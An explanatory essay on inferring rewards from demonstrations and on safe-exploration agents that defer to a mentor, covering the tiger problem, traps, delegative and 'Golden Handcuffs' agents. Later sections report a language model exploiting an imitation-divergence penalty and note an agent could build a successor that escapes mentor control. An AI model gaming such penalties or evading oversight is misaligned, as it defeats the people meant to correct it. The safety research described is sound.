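Training adjusts the rewards to bring the model's behaviour closer to the expert's. Suppose all rewards start at zero, so the model gives each of the three actions in the tiger problem a probability of one third. The recorded expert always finds the gold, never meets the tiger and never listens, so the first update raises the reward for the gold and lowers the rewards for the tiger and for listening. A Gaussian prior over the weights keeps them from growing without limit.

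The result depends on the model of the expert. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several warnings about getting that model wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that a wrong model almost always leads to wrong rewards. Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that when actions are continuous, even tiny errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

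The agent also has to infer the context of each recording, because the same behaviour can have different explanations in different contexts. Vuorio and colleagues demonstrate this with an expert that repeatedly collects a reward of 2 by one of two routes. One route has a penalty of 1 and the other has no penalty, but in one of the two contexts the unpenalised route does not lead to the reward. That context occurred 90 per cent of the time in their experiment, so most recordings show the expert taking the penalised route. A simple method that ignored context and rewarded states in proportion to the expert's visits would rate the penalised route nine times as highly as the other.

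With context inference, the agent learned rewards that led to the same performance as the true rewards. Without it, the learned rewards did not distinguish between the routes, and the agent did not take the free route even when it was available. These results come from eight training runs, with no exploration prior.

Vuorio and colleagues gave the agent the exact posterior over contexts, so their experiment does not test whether a network can learn to infer the context. Vuorio's doctoral thesis, *Advances in Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2024), reports related evidence from tasks that require no new exploratory behaviour. In three simulated control tasks, an imitator with a learned inference network matched DAgger, which can query the expert, on two and came close on the third.

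### Assigning a reward to exploration

Recordings contain little information about the scale of the rewards, so BIG rescales the inferred rewards to run from *r*_min to *r*_max, which the designer chooses. For the tiger problem, Vuorio and colleagues chose −100 and 10. They call these bounds arbitrary but say the bounds reflect how undesirable failing the task is.

The designer then lists the states where the agent may explore and gives each a reward of *k* × *r*_max. The prior on *k* covers the range from *r*_min/*r*_max to just below 1. The reward that the agent uses for planning is

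*r̄*(*s*, *a*) = *r*_max × E[*k*] in the exploratory states, and the rescaled inferred reward everywhere else

where E[*k*] is the average of *k* under the prior. Other states that the expert avoided keep their inferred rewards, so the prior gives the agent no new reason to visit them.

Finally, the agent solves the Bayes-adaptive decision process. As it acts, it updates its beliefs about the context but not about the rewards. For example, hearing a growl from the left makes it more confident that the tiger is there. Vuorio and colleagues approximate the best policy with DQN, a standard method that trains a network to estimate the value of each action.

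### Why only the average of *k* matters

For any policy in the tiger problem, let *L* be the expected discounted number of listens and *G* the expected return from everything else. If *k* were known, the policy's expected return would be *G* + 10*kL*.

The agent never observes its rewards, so its behaviour cannot depend on the true value of *k*. *G* and *L* are therefore the same whatever *k* is, and averaging over the prior gives

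*J* = *G* + 10 E[*k*] *L*

Two priors with the same average *k* give every policy the same expected return, so they have the same Bayes-optimal policy.

For example, one designer knows that each listen loses 1 point. Another believes there is a 99 per cent chance that listening is free and a 1 per cent chance that each listen is as bad as meeting the tiger. The average *k* is −0.1 in both cases, so both agents listen until one side leads by three. If listening really is as bad as meeting the tiger, that policy loses more than 400 points on average.

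Schwarzer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, adapted from Ramachandran and Amir. For any uncertain reward function with bounded returns, a policy has the highest expected return exactly when it is optimal for the average reward function.

The spread of the prior would matter if the agent could observe its rewards. Suppose an agent with a flat prior on *k* from −10 to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 sees the reward for its first listen. There is a 1 in 11 chance that listening has a positive reward, in which case the agent could listen forever and collect about 500 points on average. This possibility makes the first listen worthwhile, with an expected return of about −5, compared with −45 for opening a door at random. In the actual problem, the flat prior would do little harm, because the agent would correct it after seeing a single reward of −1 and then keep listening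 until one side led by three.

The spread also matters to a designer who cares about more than the average return. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers policies chosen by a risk-averse criterion such as *conditional value at risk*, the average result over a worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1 per cent. Suppose the designer who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that listening is very harmful judges policies by the worst 1 per cent of reward functions. Under those reward functions, listening once before opening a door has an expected return of −106.5, so opening a door at random is better. The designer who knows that the penalty for listening is 1 would still have the agent listen.

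Averaging over inferred rewards can also lead an agent away from what the expert did, a warning that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute to Choi and Kim (2011). Suppose an expert chose option A over option B, and the agent gives a 90 per cent chance to A being better by 1 point and a 10 per cent chance to B being better by 20. On average B is 1.1 points better, so the Bayes-optimal agent picks B, the option the expert rejected.

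This cannot happen if the expert's policy is optimal for every reward function that the posterior allows, because it is then optimal for their average. But the usual models of the expert allow for mistakes, so they give some probability to reward functions that conflict with the expert's choices. In practice, BIG uses the most probable set of weights to approximate the average, which makes it less sensitive to unlikely extreme rewards.

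### Experiments with the exploration prior

Vuorio and colleagues tested BIG in the tiger problem with a range of uniform priors on *k*, using ten training runs and hearing that was right 85 per cent of the time. The agents listened more and found the gold more often as the average *k* rose towards 1, and listened less as it fell. This is their evidence for the claim about any prior. Varying the average was a sensible way to test the claim, since no other property of the prior affects the optimal policy.

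The baseline was *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a common way to infer rewards from recordings, used without an exploration prior. It did not produce the desired listening. Most earlier remedies for the imitation gap could not serve as baselines because they need either the true reward or information that only the expert has. The comparison therefore shows that adding a reward for listening helps, but not that BIG is better than other ways of adding one.

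The largest test was a maze with two doors. The agent saw the maze from above as pixel images. It started midway between the doors and could move in four directions or listen from any square. Listening once revealed where the gold was. After finding the gold or the tiger, the agent returned to a nearby square and continued, so a wrong door did not end the run. The expert always took the shortest path to the gold and never listened.

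With a suitable prior, the agent performed about as well as one trained on a reward function written by hand. A middle range of values for the average *k* worked this well, but some other values led to too much or too little exploration. Without the exploration prior, the agent began by choosing a door at random. These results come from eight training runs, and the handwritten reward was also the measure of performance.

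The listed setting for the maze was *k* = 0.01, with reward bounds of −0.05 and 1. A flat prior over that range would give *k* an average of 0.475, so each listen would seem nearly half as good as finding the gold. If collecting the gold again takes at least three steps, with no reward in between, endless listening would earn more per step than collecting the gold, and the Bayes-optimal agent would never need to open a door.

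The maze shows that BIG can work with images and a larger state space, but it is a small problem in which a single listen removes all doubt. Vuorio says the results in the thesis are limited to relatively small problems.

### The flattest prior in the tiger problem

With a flat prior on *k* over the whole allowed range, from −10 to 1, the agent plans as if each listen had a penalty of 45, so it opens a door at random, as the copier does. The planning is correct, but under this prior it gives the agent no advantage over copying. The figures in this part are calculated from the stated rewards and a hearing accuracy of 0.85, without discounting. They are not results from the experiments with BIG.

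One listen raises the expected reward from opening a door by 38.5 points, from −45 to −6.5. Listening therefore becomes worthwhile when its average penalty falls below 38.5, which corresponds to an average *k* above −3.85. At lower penalties, the agent listens for longer.

| Average penalty for a listen under the prior | Bayes-optimal plan | Chance of finding the gold | Expected return if the real penalty is 1 |
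|---|---|---|---|
| Above 38.5 | Open a door at random | 50% | −45 |
| 7.8 to 38.5 | Listen once | 85% | −7.5 |
| 1.8 to 7.8 | Listen until one side leads by two | 97.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.34 to 1.8 | Listen until one side leads by three | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| 0.06 to 0.34 | Listen until one side leads by four | 99.9% | 4.2 |

The designer doesn't need to know the penalty precisely. Any average between 0.06 and 7.8 gives a return of at least 4.0, only 1.2 points below the best possible. But some prior knowledge is necessary, because several priors that might seem uninformative lead to very different behaviour:

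| Prior on the reward for a listen | Average reward | Bayes-optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from −100 to 10 | −45 | Open a door at random |
| Penalty from 0.01 to 100, flat on a logarithmic scale | −10.9 | Listen once |
| Flat from −10 to 0 | −5 | Listen until one side leads by two |
| Flat from −9 to 10 | +0.5 | Listen forever |

The prior that is flat from −10 to 0 works fairly well because it contains useful information. It rules out a positive reward for listening and limits the penalty for each listen to the value of the gold. A designer could reasonably know both facts without knowing the exact penalty.

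Under a flat prior over the full range, increasing the tiger's penalty can make the agent less careful. The expected reward for listening is halfway between the rewards for the tiger and the gold, the same as for opening a door at random. Listening once is therefore worthwhile only if opening a door afterwards has a positive expected reward. With a hearing accuracy of 0.85, this is true only if the tiger's penalty is below about 57. The agent listens before choosing a door if the penalty is 50, but guesses if it is 100, because the larger penalty also widens the range of possible penalties for listening.

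The same flat prior can give good behaviour if the agent hears more accurately. With the perfect hearing that Vuorio and colleagues assume in their explanation, listening once and then taking the gold has an expected return of −45 + 10 = −35, which is better than guessing. The agent listens only if its hearing accuracy is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The flat prior therefore gives good behaviour in their explanation of the problem but not in the version they used for experiments.

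### When listening has a positive reward

Without discounting, endless listening is optimal whenever its average reward is positive, because the total grows without limit while the gold gives only 10. Discounting raises the threshold slightly. At γ = 0.99, a reward of *c* on every step adds up to 100*c*, so endless listening is better than even a certain 10 points when *c* exceeds 0.1. The average *k* only has to exceed 0.01.

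Vuorio and colleagues report a different pattern. Their agents listened endlessly at an average *k* of 1, but below 1 they found the gold more often as *k* approached 1. With the stated rewards and exact planning, every average between 0.01 and 1 should also have led to endless listening. The 50-step limit on their training runs does not explain the difference. At *k* = 0.1, for example, 50 listens are worth about 39 points, far more than the gold.

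The state that the agent enters after the game ends may explain this. The stated reward there is zero, but BIG infers a separate reward for each state, including this one. Vuorio and colleagues then rescale and normalise the rewards before training, so the end state's reward may not stay at zero. If it were the maximum of 10 on every step, the agent would behave as reported. Ending the game would be attractive for any *k* below 1, but at *k* = 1 listening would give the same reward without any risk of meeting the tiger, so the agent would never open a door.

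If this explanation is right, each listen also delays the end state by one step, which adds about 10 to the effective penalty for listening. An agent with the flat prior would still open a door at random. But an agent with the correct value of *k*, −0.1, would act as if the penalty for a listen were 11, so it would listen only once and meet the tiger in 15 per cent of runs. To choose *k* sensibly, a designer would therefore need to know what reward the agent expects after the run ends.

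Vuorio and colleagues justify the rescaling by saying that a linear transformation of the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged over an infinite horizon. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant does leave it unchanged, but only if the constant is also added after the game ends. Adding 10 to every reward except the one for the end state would give the agent a reason to delay opening a door.

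### What the designer has to supply

The exploration prior determines how much reward the agent gives up to find out what the expert already knew, which the recordings cannot show. The designer also has to supply the reward bounds, a list of states that are safe to explore, the context probabilities and a simulator. In the experiments, the designer also supplied the exact rule for inferring the context.

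In the tiger problem, once the designer has set the bounds at −100 and 10 and chosen *k*, the recordings add little beyond showing that the gold is the good outcome and the tiger the bad one. Demonstrations are more useful in tasks such as driving, which have many outcomes whose rewards would be hard to write down. A designer might be able to estimate the penalty for slowing down to look without being able to specify everything that makes a good driver.

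Sometimes the designer can measure how much exploring reduces the reward. Suppose a fruit-picking robot takes ten seconds to pick a fruit and one second to turn it round to inspect it. If the only drawback of inspecting is the lost time, each inspection reduces the reward by about a tenth of the value of a fruit, so *k* is about −0.1. The table for the tiger problem suggests that such a rough estimate can be good enough.

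Data from earlier tasks could also supply the estimate. Schwarzer and colleagues use tasks with known rewards to train a network to predict rewards from behaviour. The states with known rewards do not have to appear in the recordings, so the training data could include rewards for listening even if no expert listened. With enough data, the network's prediction approaches the average reward given the observed behaviour, which is the number BIG needs. For example, if listening had an average penalty of 3 in similar tasks, the agent would listen until one side led by two. But the new task has to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested their method on imperfect demonstrators, not on an imitation gap.

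More demonstrations from the same expert would not help, even if the agent could choose the most informative starting state for each one, as it can in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the tiger problem, the expert would go straight to the gold from any starting state.

Another approach is to change the teacher. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) trains a teacher that has extra information but limits it to behaviour the student can imitate, and shows theoretically that the student can do about as well as with direct reinforcement learning. The method of Mammadov and colleagues also restricts what the teacher can use. Both methods need a teacher that the designer can retrain, so neither can help when the only data are recordings of people.

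Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move around near steep ledges. The expert knows where the ledges are and stays well away from them, so the demonstrations never show how to approach one carefully. A robot that doesn't know where the ledges are may need to move slowly and turn round when it detects one. To use BIG here, the designer must already know that moving slowly near a ledge is safe. Vuorio and colleagues suggest finding safe exploratory states by watching other policies that are not expert but behave safely in the same environment.

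## Irreversible mistakes and agents that defer to a mentor

A robot that discovers a steep ledge by falling off it may get no chance to do better next time. The bottom of the ledge is a *trap* if no later action can undo the fall. When an environment contains traps, a flat prior can stop an agent from ever using a harmless action, or let it risk all its future reward. Several researchers have therefore combined Bayesian planning with a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that can act in the agent's place.

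### A lever with an unknown risk

On every turn, an agent can take a safe action for a reward of 0.5 or pull a lever for a reward of 1. Each pull has the same unknown chance *p* of ruin, in which case the agent receives nothing on that turn or any later one. The prior on *p* is uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the safe action gives a total discounted reward of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

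Averaged over the prior, the chance of surviving *n* pulls is 1/(*n* + 1). Always pulling is therefore worth

1/2 + 0.99/3 + 0.99²/4 + … ≈ 3.7

Pulling the lever once and then playing safe is worth about 25. Any plan that starts with a pull is worth less than 50, because the first pull has an even chance of ruin and an agent that survives can collect at most 100 in total. No such plan can beat the safe action, so the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the lever.

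If the lever is harmless, the agent gives up half of the achievable return and never finds out. The slot-machine agent described earlier makes this mistake only after an unlucky first play. But caution is often right, because even with a known risk, pulling is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 1 per cent. An agent with a prior that is flat from 0 to 0.01 pulls at once and expects a return of about 69. It gets 100 if the lever is harmless, but only about 16 if the real risk is 5 per cent per pull.

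An agent with no action it knows to be safe has to risk ruin. Suppose it must pull one of two levers every turn and has the same flat prior for each. If one lever is harmless and the other always brings ruin, the agent is ruined in half of all runs. Planning cannot help, because nothing distinguishes the levers before the first pull.

The situation changes if the agent can watch somebody else pull the lever.

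| Safe pulls observed | Chance that the next pull brings ruin | Chance of ruin within 100 pulls | Value of always pulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 90% | 21 |
| 30 | 3.1% | 76% | 37 |
| 61 | 1.6% | 62% | 50.2 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 33% | 72 |

The agent starts pulling after observing 61 safe pulls. By its own estimate, it then has a 62 per cent chance of ruin within the next 100 turns. It accepts this risk because the lever gives twice the reward until then, and because the lever has a fair chance of being much safer than the average suggests. A designer who considers ruin worse than a reward of zero has to set the rewards to reflect that.

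### Priors that no algorithm can learn

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of possible worlds much like the earlier two-button example, where one button leads to a reward on every later step and the other to nothing forever. No algorithm can do well in both worlds, however long it runs.

A prior that gives weight to both worlds is *unlearnable*, meaning that no algorithm's average regret per turn shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient. Such a prior still has a Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under the prior but can still do badly in one of the worlds.

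Some priors with traps are learnable. Suppose the tiger problem is changed so that opening a door commits the agent for good. The gold door gives a reward of 10 on every later turn, and the tiger's door gives nothing. An agent that knows its hearing is 85 per cent accurate can listen until it is almost certain, and the share of its return that it loses approaches zero as it becomes more patient. This works because the agent can safely get the information it needs by listening, whereas the lever problem offers no safe way to get it.

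Low regret does not guarantee survival, however. If a coin toss inside the environment decides which of two actions is the trap, there is only one possible world, and even the optimal policy for that world can do no better than a random guess. The agent has no regret, although it is ruined just as often as before.

Most published regret guarantees avoid the problem of traps by assuming either that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment restarts after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for environments that restart eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or surgical robot that can't be trained in a fully realistic simulation.

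### Exploring until something breaks

A designer might set a weaker standard than low regret, such as *strong asymptotic optimality*. This only requires the agent to do as well as possible from its current position, in the limit, in every computable environment. An agent at the bottom of a ledge can meet this standard by eventually doing as well as possible from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even the modest guarantee of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. With probability 1, any event either happens to an asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation.

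The argument starts by showing that the agent must try everything infinitely often:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although it has endless opportunities.
2. Another computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but pays the maximum reward forever if the agent tries once more.
3. The agent has to be optimal in that environment too, so it cannot stop trying.
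4. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004 per cent, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible. An agent already in heaven could stop exploring. But the known agents with this kind of guarantee, including BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, explore in the same way whether or not there is a heaven. The guarantees for these two agents hold only for the average over time, and the theorem is slightly weaker for them: an event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

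This can go wrong in the lever example. Thompson sampling draws a value of *p* from its posterior and pulls the lever if the value is below about 1 per cent. With a flat prior, that happens about once in 101 turns, so the agent will probably pull within its first 100 turns, whatever the real risk is.

A Bayes-optimal agent can decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable in light of their theorem. This reluctance to explore, which looked like a defect with slot machines, helps protect the agent here, although it may also cause the agent to miss something valuable.

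Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

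### Delegating risky actions

Kosoy's delegative agent can also hand any decision to a mentor, then observe the mentor's action and the result. It begins with a flat prior over *N* hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the mentor behaves. The environments have a finite number of states and actions. The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and looks up the optimal policy for that hypothesis.
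2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on its list. If so, it takes the action itself. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on everything it observes, and drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

The check works because the mentor, by assumption, never enters a trap. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is safe. The mentor must also have at least a small probability of taking an optimal action in every state.

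The agent can become much better than its mentor, even if the mentor picks the best action only 2 per cent of the time, as long as the mentor's other choices do no permanent damage. An agent that always delegated would perform only as well as the mentor.

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound on the share of return lost shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound falls to a tenth of its previous value and the agent delegates about ten times as many decisions. A flat prior can therefore be safe in an environment with traps, given a suitable mentor. But the bound also grows slightly faster than *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses, so multiplying *N* by 100 makes the bound more than 1,000 times larger.

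In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy considered an agent that knows neither the environment nor the rewards. The mentor knows both and is more likely to take better actions. In one example, the agent has three actions. One leads to a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The mentor almost never chooses the trap, but picks between the other two almost evenly, so it gets about half of the maximum reward. The agent delegates at first and counts how often the mentor takes each action. It then repeats the mentor's most frequent action forever and gets nearly the maximum reward.

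The same idea could supply the missing penalty for listening in the tiger problem. Suppose the mentor also has to listen, and acts optimally. If the mentor opens a door only when one side leads by three growls, the agent can infer, without observing any rewards, that the penalty for each listen is between about 0.34 and 1.8.

The post also explains why the mentor has to know something the agent doesn't. If an action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and the agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in, only outside knowledge can help. If the mentor is also unsure about the environment, the agent can at best do what is Bayes-optimal under the mentor's beliefs, which requires those beliefs to be well calibrated.

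### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) dropped the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. Its agent adds models of the world to a set, most probable first under the posterior, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

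This makes the agent wait much longer before pulling the lever itself. With β at 0.95 and a fine grid of possible risks, it needs to see about 300 safe pulls first, while the ordinary Bayesian agent needs 61.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the return that mentor would get in that world. The agent defers if this return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case return of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

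The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, the agent's class of models includes one that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The same construction traps an agent with a dogmatic prior, but here it helps the designer. While that model remains among the agent's top models, causing the event has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

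The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the prior weight of the true world, and *c* is the twin's weight as a fraction of *w*. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even know about it, provided that a program could recognise it within set limits on time and memory. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If *c* and *w* are both one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. A long period of mentor control at the start could help by raising the weight of the true world.

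### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar caution without a worst-case calculation. Its agent maximises expected return under a universal prior, as AIXI does, but its prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is a large number chosen by the designer. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1.

After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent is confident that familiar behaviour will keep producing them. Something new could improve its reward to 1 at most, but might lead to −*L* forever. If an action has a probability *q* of doing so, its value, as a discounted average reward per turn, is at most

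1 − *q*(*L* + 1)

With *L* = 100, this falls to −1 when *q* reaches about 2 per cent. The agent is therefore reluctant to try anything whose consequences it cannot confidently predict.

If the agent in the lever problem believes that ruin means −100 on every later turn, it needs to observe about 20,000 safe pulls before it uses the lever. If it faces two untested levers, pulling either has a value far below −1, so it calls the mentor.

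#### When the mentor takes over

The agent may have one mentor or several. On each turn *t*, unless a mentor is already in control, it follows these rules:

1. It calculates the value of the Bayes-optimal policy. If the value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for that turn.
2. With probability *t*^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes control for ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) turns.
3. In all other cases, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

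The first rule is for safety. The expected number of turns on which it applies, over the agent's whole life, is at most (*L*/(1 − γ)) ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior weight of the true world. For *L* = 100, γ = 0.99 and *w* = one in a million, the bound is about 138,000 turns.

The second rule lets the agent learn about good strategies that it would not try on its own. The share of time under mentor control falls to zero, but very slowly. At γ = 0.99, around the millionth turn, each turn has a 1 per cent chance of starting a spell of mentor control that lasts about 230 turns, so mentors are in charge about 70 per cent of the time. The share falls to 10 per cent only after about 50 billion turns. At γ = 0.9, the spells are much shorter, and the share is below 20 per cent by the millionth turn.

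#### Performance

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that regret against the best mentor is at most of order *T*^(2/3), up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. This limit applies to the number of turns, out of the first *T*, on which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's. If *T* grows a thousandfold, the limit grows about a hundredfold, so the maximum share of such turns falls about tenfold. The result improves on the 2020 agent, which had no guaranteed rate and only one mentor.

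The comparison always starts from the agent's current situation, not from the beginning of the run, so an agent already in a trap would have no regret by this measure if the mentor could do no better from there. The performance theorem therefore needs a separate safety theorem alongside it.

The constants are also large. One term in the detailed bound on squared losses is 6(*L* + 1)²*T*^(2/3). With *L* = 100, this term exceeds the largest possible total until *T* is above 200 trillion. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but nobody has tested this.

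#### Safety

Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event *E*, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. There is a constant *C* such that, if

*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*)

the agent's own planning never causes *E* before a mentor has caused it. If the mentors never do, the event never happens through the agent's actions. The proof uses the twin worlds again:

1. The universal prior includes worlds that behave normally until a short program recognises *E*, then pay −*L* forever.
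2. Before *E* happens for the first time, experience gives no evidence against these worlds.
3. When the agent considers an action that would cause *E*, they still have a substantial combined weight. With *L* large enough, the value of the action is −1 or less.
4. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never picks this one.

The protection weakens gradually once a mentor has caused the event. If *L* is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own planning cannot cause the event until about the 37th occurrence.

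Safety and guaranteed performance trade off against each other, because each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the required *L*. If *K*(*E*) and *C* add up to 30 bits, *L* has to be about a billion, and the performance bound then gives no guarantee for the first 10⁵⁶ turns.

#### Limits

No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior is universal. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks approximate such a prior well enough for a practical version, and they say experiments are needed to show whether the balance between caution and performance is workable.

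The agent will also avoid an achievement that is easy to describe but that no mentor could manage, for the same reason it avoids a catastrophe. More adventurous mentors would relax this limit, but the designer would have to know they were safe.

The mentors must avoid catastrophe even in situations that the agent's planning has led to and that they might never have entered themselves. The agent could also build a successor that doesn't defer to a mentor, and a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may have no way to stop the successor.

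### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent doesn't need a Bayesian posterior to decide when to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) treats each step's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which reflects how small risks accumulate. For example, an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe on each step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

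*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this approach to an agent that also has to earn reward. The agent measures how far its current state is from states where it has already asked for help. It takes the action it is considering if the mentor took that action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise it asks. The main assumption is that an action the mentor chose in one state is nearly as good in a similar one.

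This comparison is stricter than the one for Golden Handcuffs. The mentor and the agent start from the same state but follow their own paths, so if the agent enters a trap that the mentor avoids, it has regret on every later step. Plaut and colleagues proved that both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the run, even with infinitely many states. They know of no earlier proof of this kind for such environments.

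Regret and the number of questions both grow at most in proportion to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, *T* raised to this power is about 32,000 with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The agent has to ask in every region it might visit, and the number of regions grows exponentially with *n*. The method also needs a perfect way to measure similarity and a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use, and suggest that previously recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

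In robotics, the mentor can be a cautious policy that the robot already has. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) derives such a policy from recorded data or a simulator. Its method, SOOPER, adds the harm done so far in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking one more exploratory action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total reaches a set limit, the robot switches immediately. In the robot's internal simulations, the run ends at that point, which favours learning better behaviour that doesn't trigger the switch.

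Wendl and colleagues proved that the method stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that it converges to an optimal policy. They also tested it on a physical robot and on standard benchmarks, where it outperformed other methods. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly, and that the robot's estimate of its uncertainty is reliable. Unlike the Golden Handcuffs agent, the method also requires the designer to be able to measure harm.

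### Staying close to a copied policy

Developers of language models often try to prevent harmful plans by training a model for reward while penalising it for diverging too far from a model that only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this can fail when the imitator is Bayesian. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator cannot rule out that people would start to behave in some simple new way, and maximising the reward is often simple to describe. If the imitator gives this possibility a weight of one in a thousand, a reward maximiser can behave that way from then on with a total divergence from the imitator of only about 10 bits. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. When the researchers trained Mixtral-8x7B this way, it exploited the imitator's failure to rule out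 simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when uncertain avoids the problem, because it withholds probability from actions on which its plausible models disagree.

### Comparison with pure imitation

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which asks for help, also learns from a mentor as it acts. The main difference is that it has no goal of its own.

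| Agent | Performance | Safety | What the mentor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator that asks for help | Comes to behave like the mentor | Never chooses an action by itself more often than the mentor would, while it keeps the true model | Perform the task well |
| Kosoy's delegative agent | Close to optimal if it is patient enough | Avoids traps with high probability | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally |
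| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | Eventually at least as good as the mentor | Probably never causes a new event of a given class | Never cause a catastrophe |
| Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent | At least about as good as the best mentor on nearly all turns | Its planning never causes a simple event first, if *L* is large enough | Never cause a catastrophe, even in situations the agent created |

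Planning improves most on imitation when the mentor is safe but not very skilled. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 0.5. An accurate imitator will always average 0.75 per turn. The pessimistic agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Unlike the imitator, however, the planning agents have a reason to look for unusual strategies. If the reward is badly specified, they may find a harmful one that no mentor would have thought of. The safety theorems exclude such a strategy only if it causes a new event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise, so they may not cover harms that are complicated or resemble ordinary events.

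The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. A human pilot might never attempt a certain fatal sequence of manoeuvres because it is long and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger if an autopilot began it. A supervisor who only vetoes bad actions would miss such a sequence. The agents in the table can avoid it because they rely on what the mentor does, not on the mentor's ability to judge their plans.

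The theorems for all of these agents assume that the mentor's choices depend only on the state or history that the agent also sees. A mentor who can see through the doors in the tiger problem breaks this assumption, and ordinary imitation also fails with such an expert.
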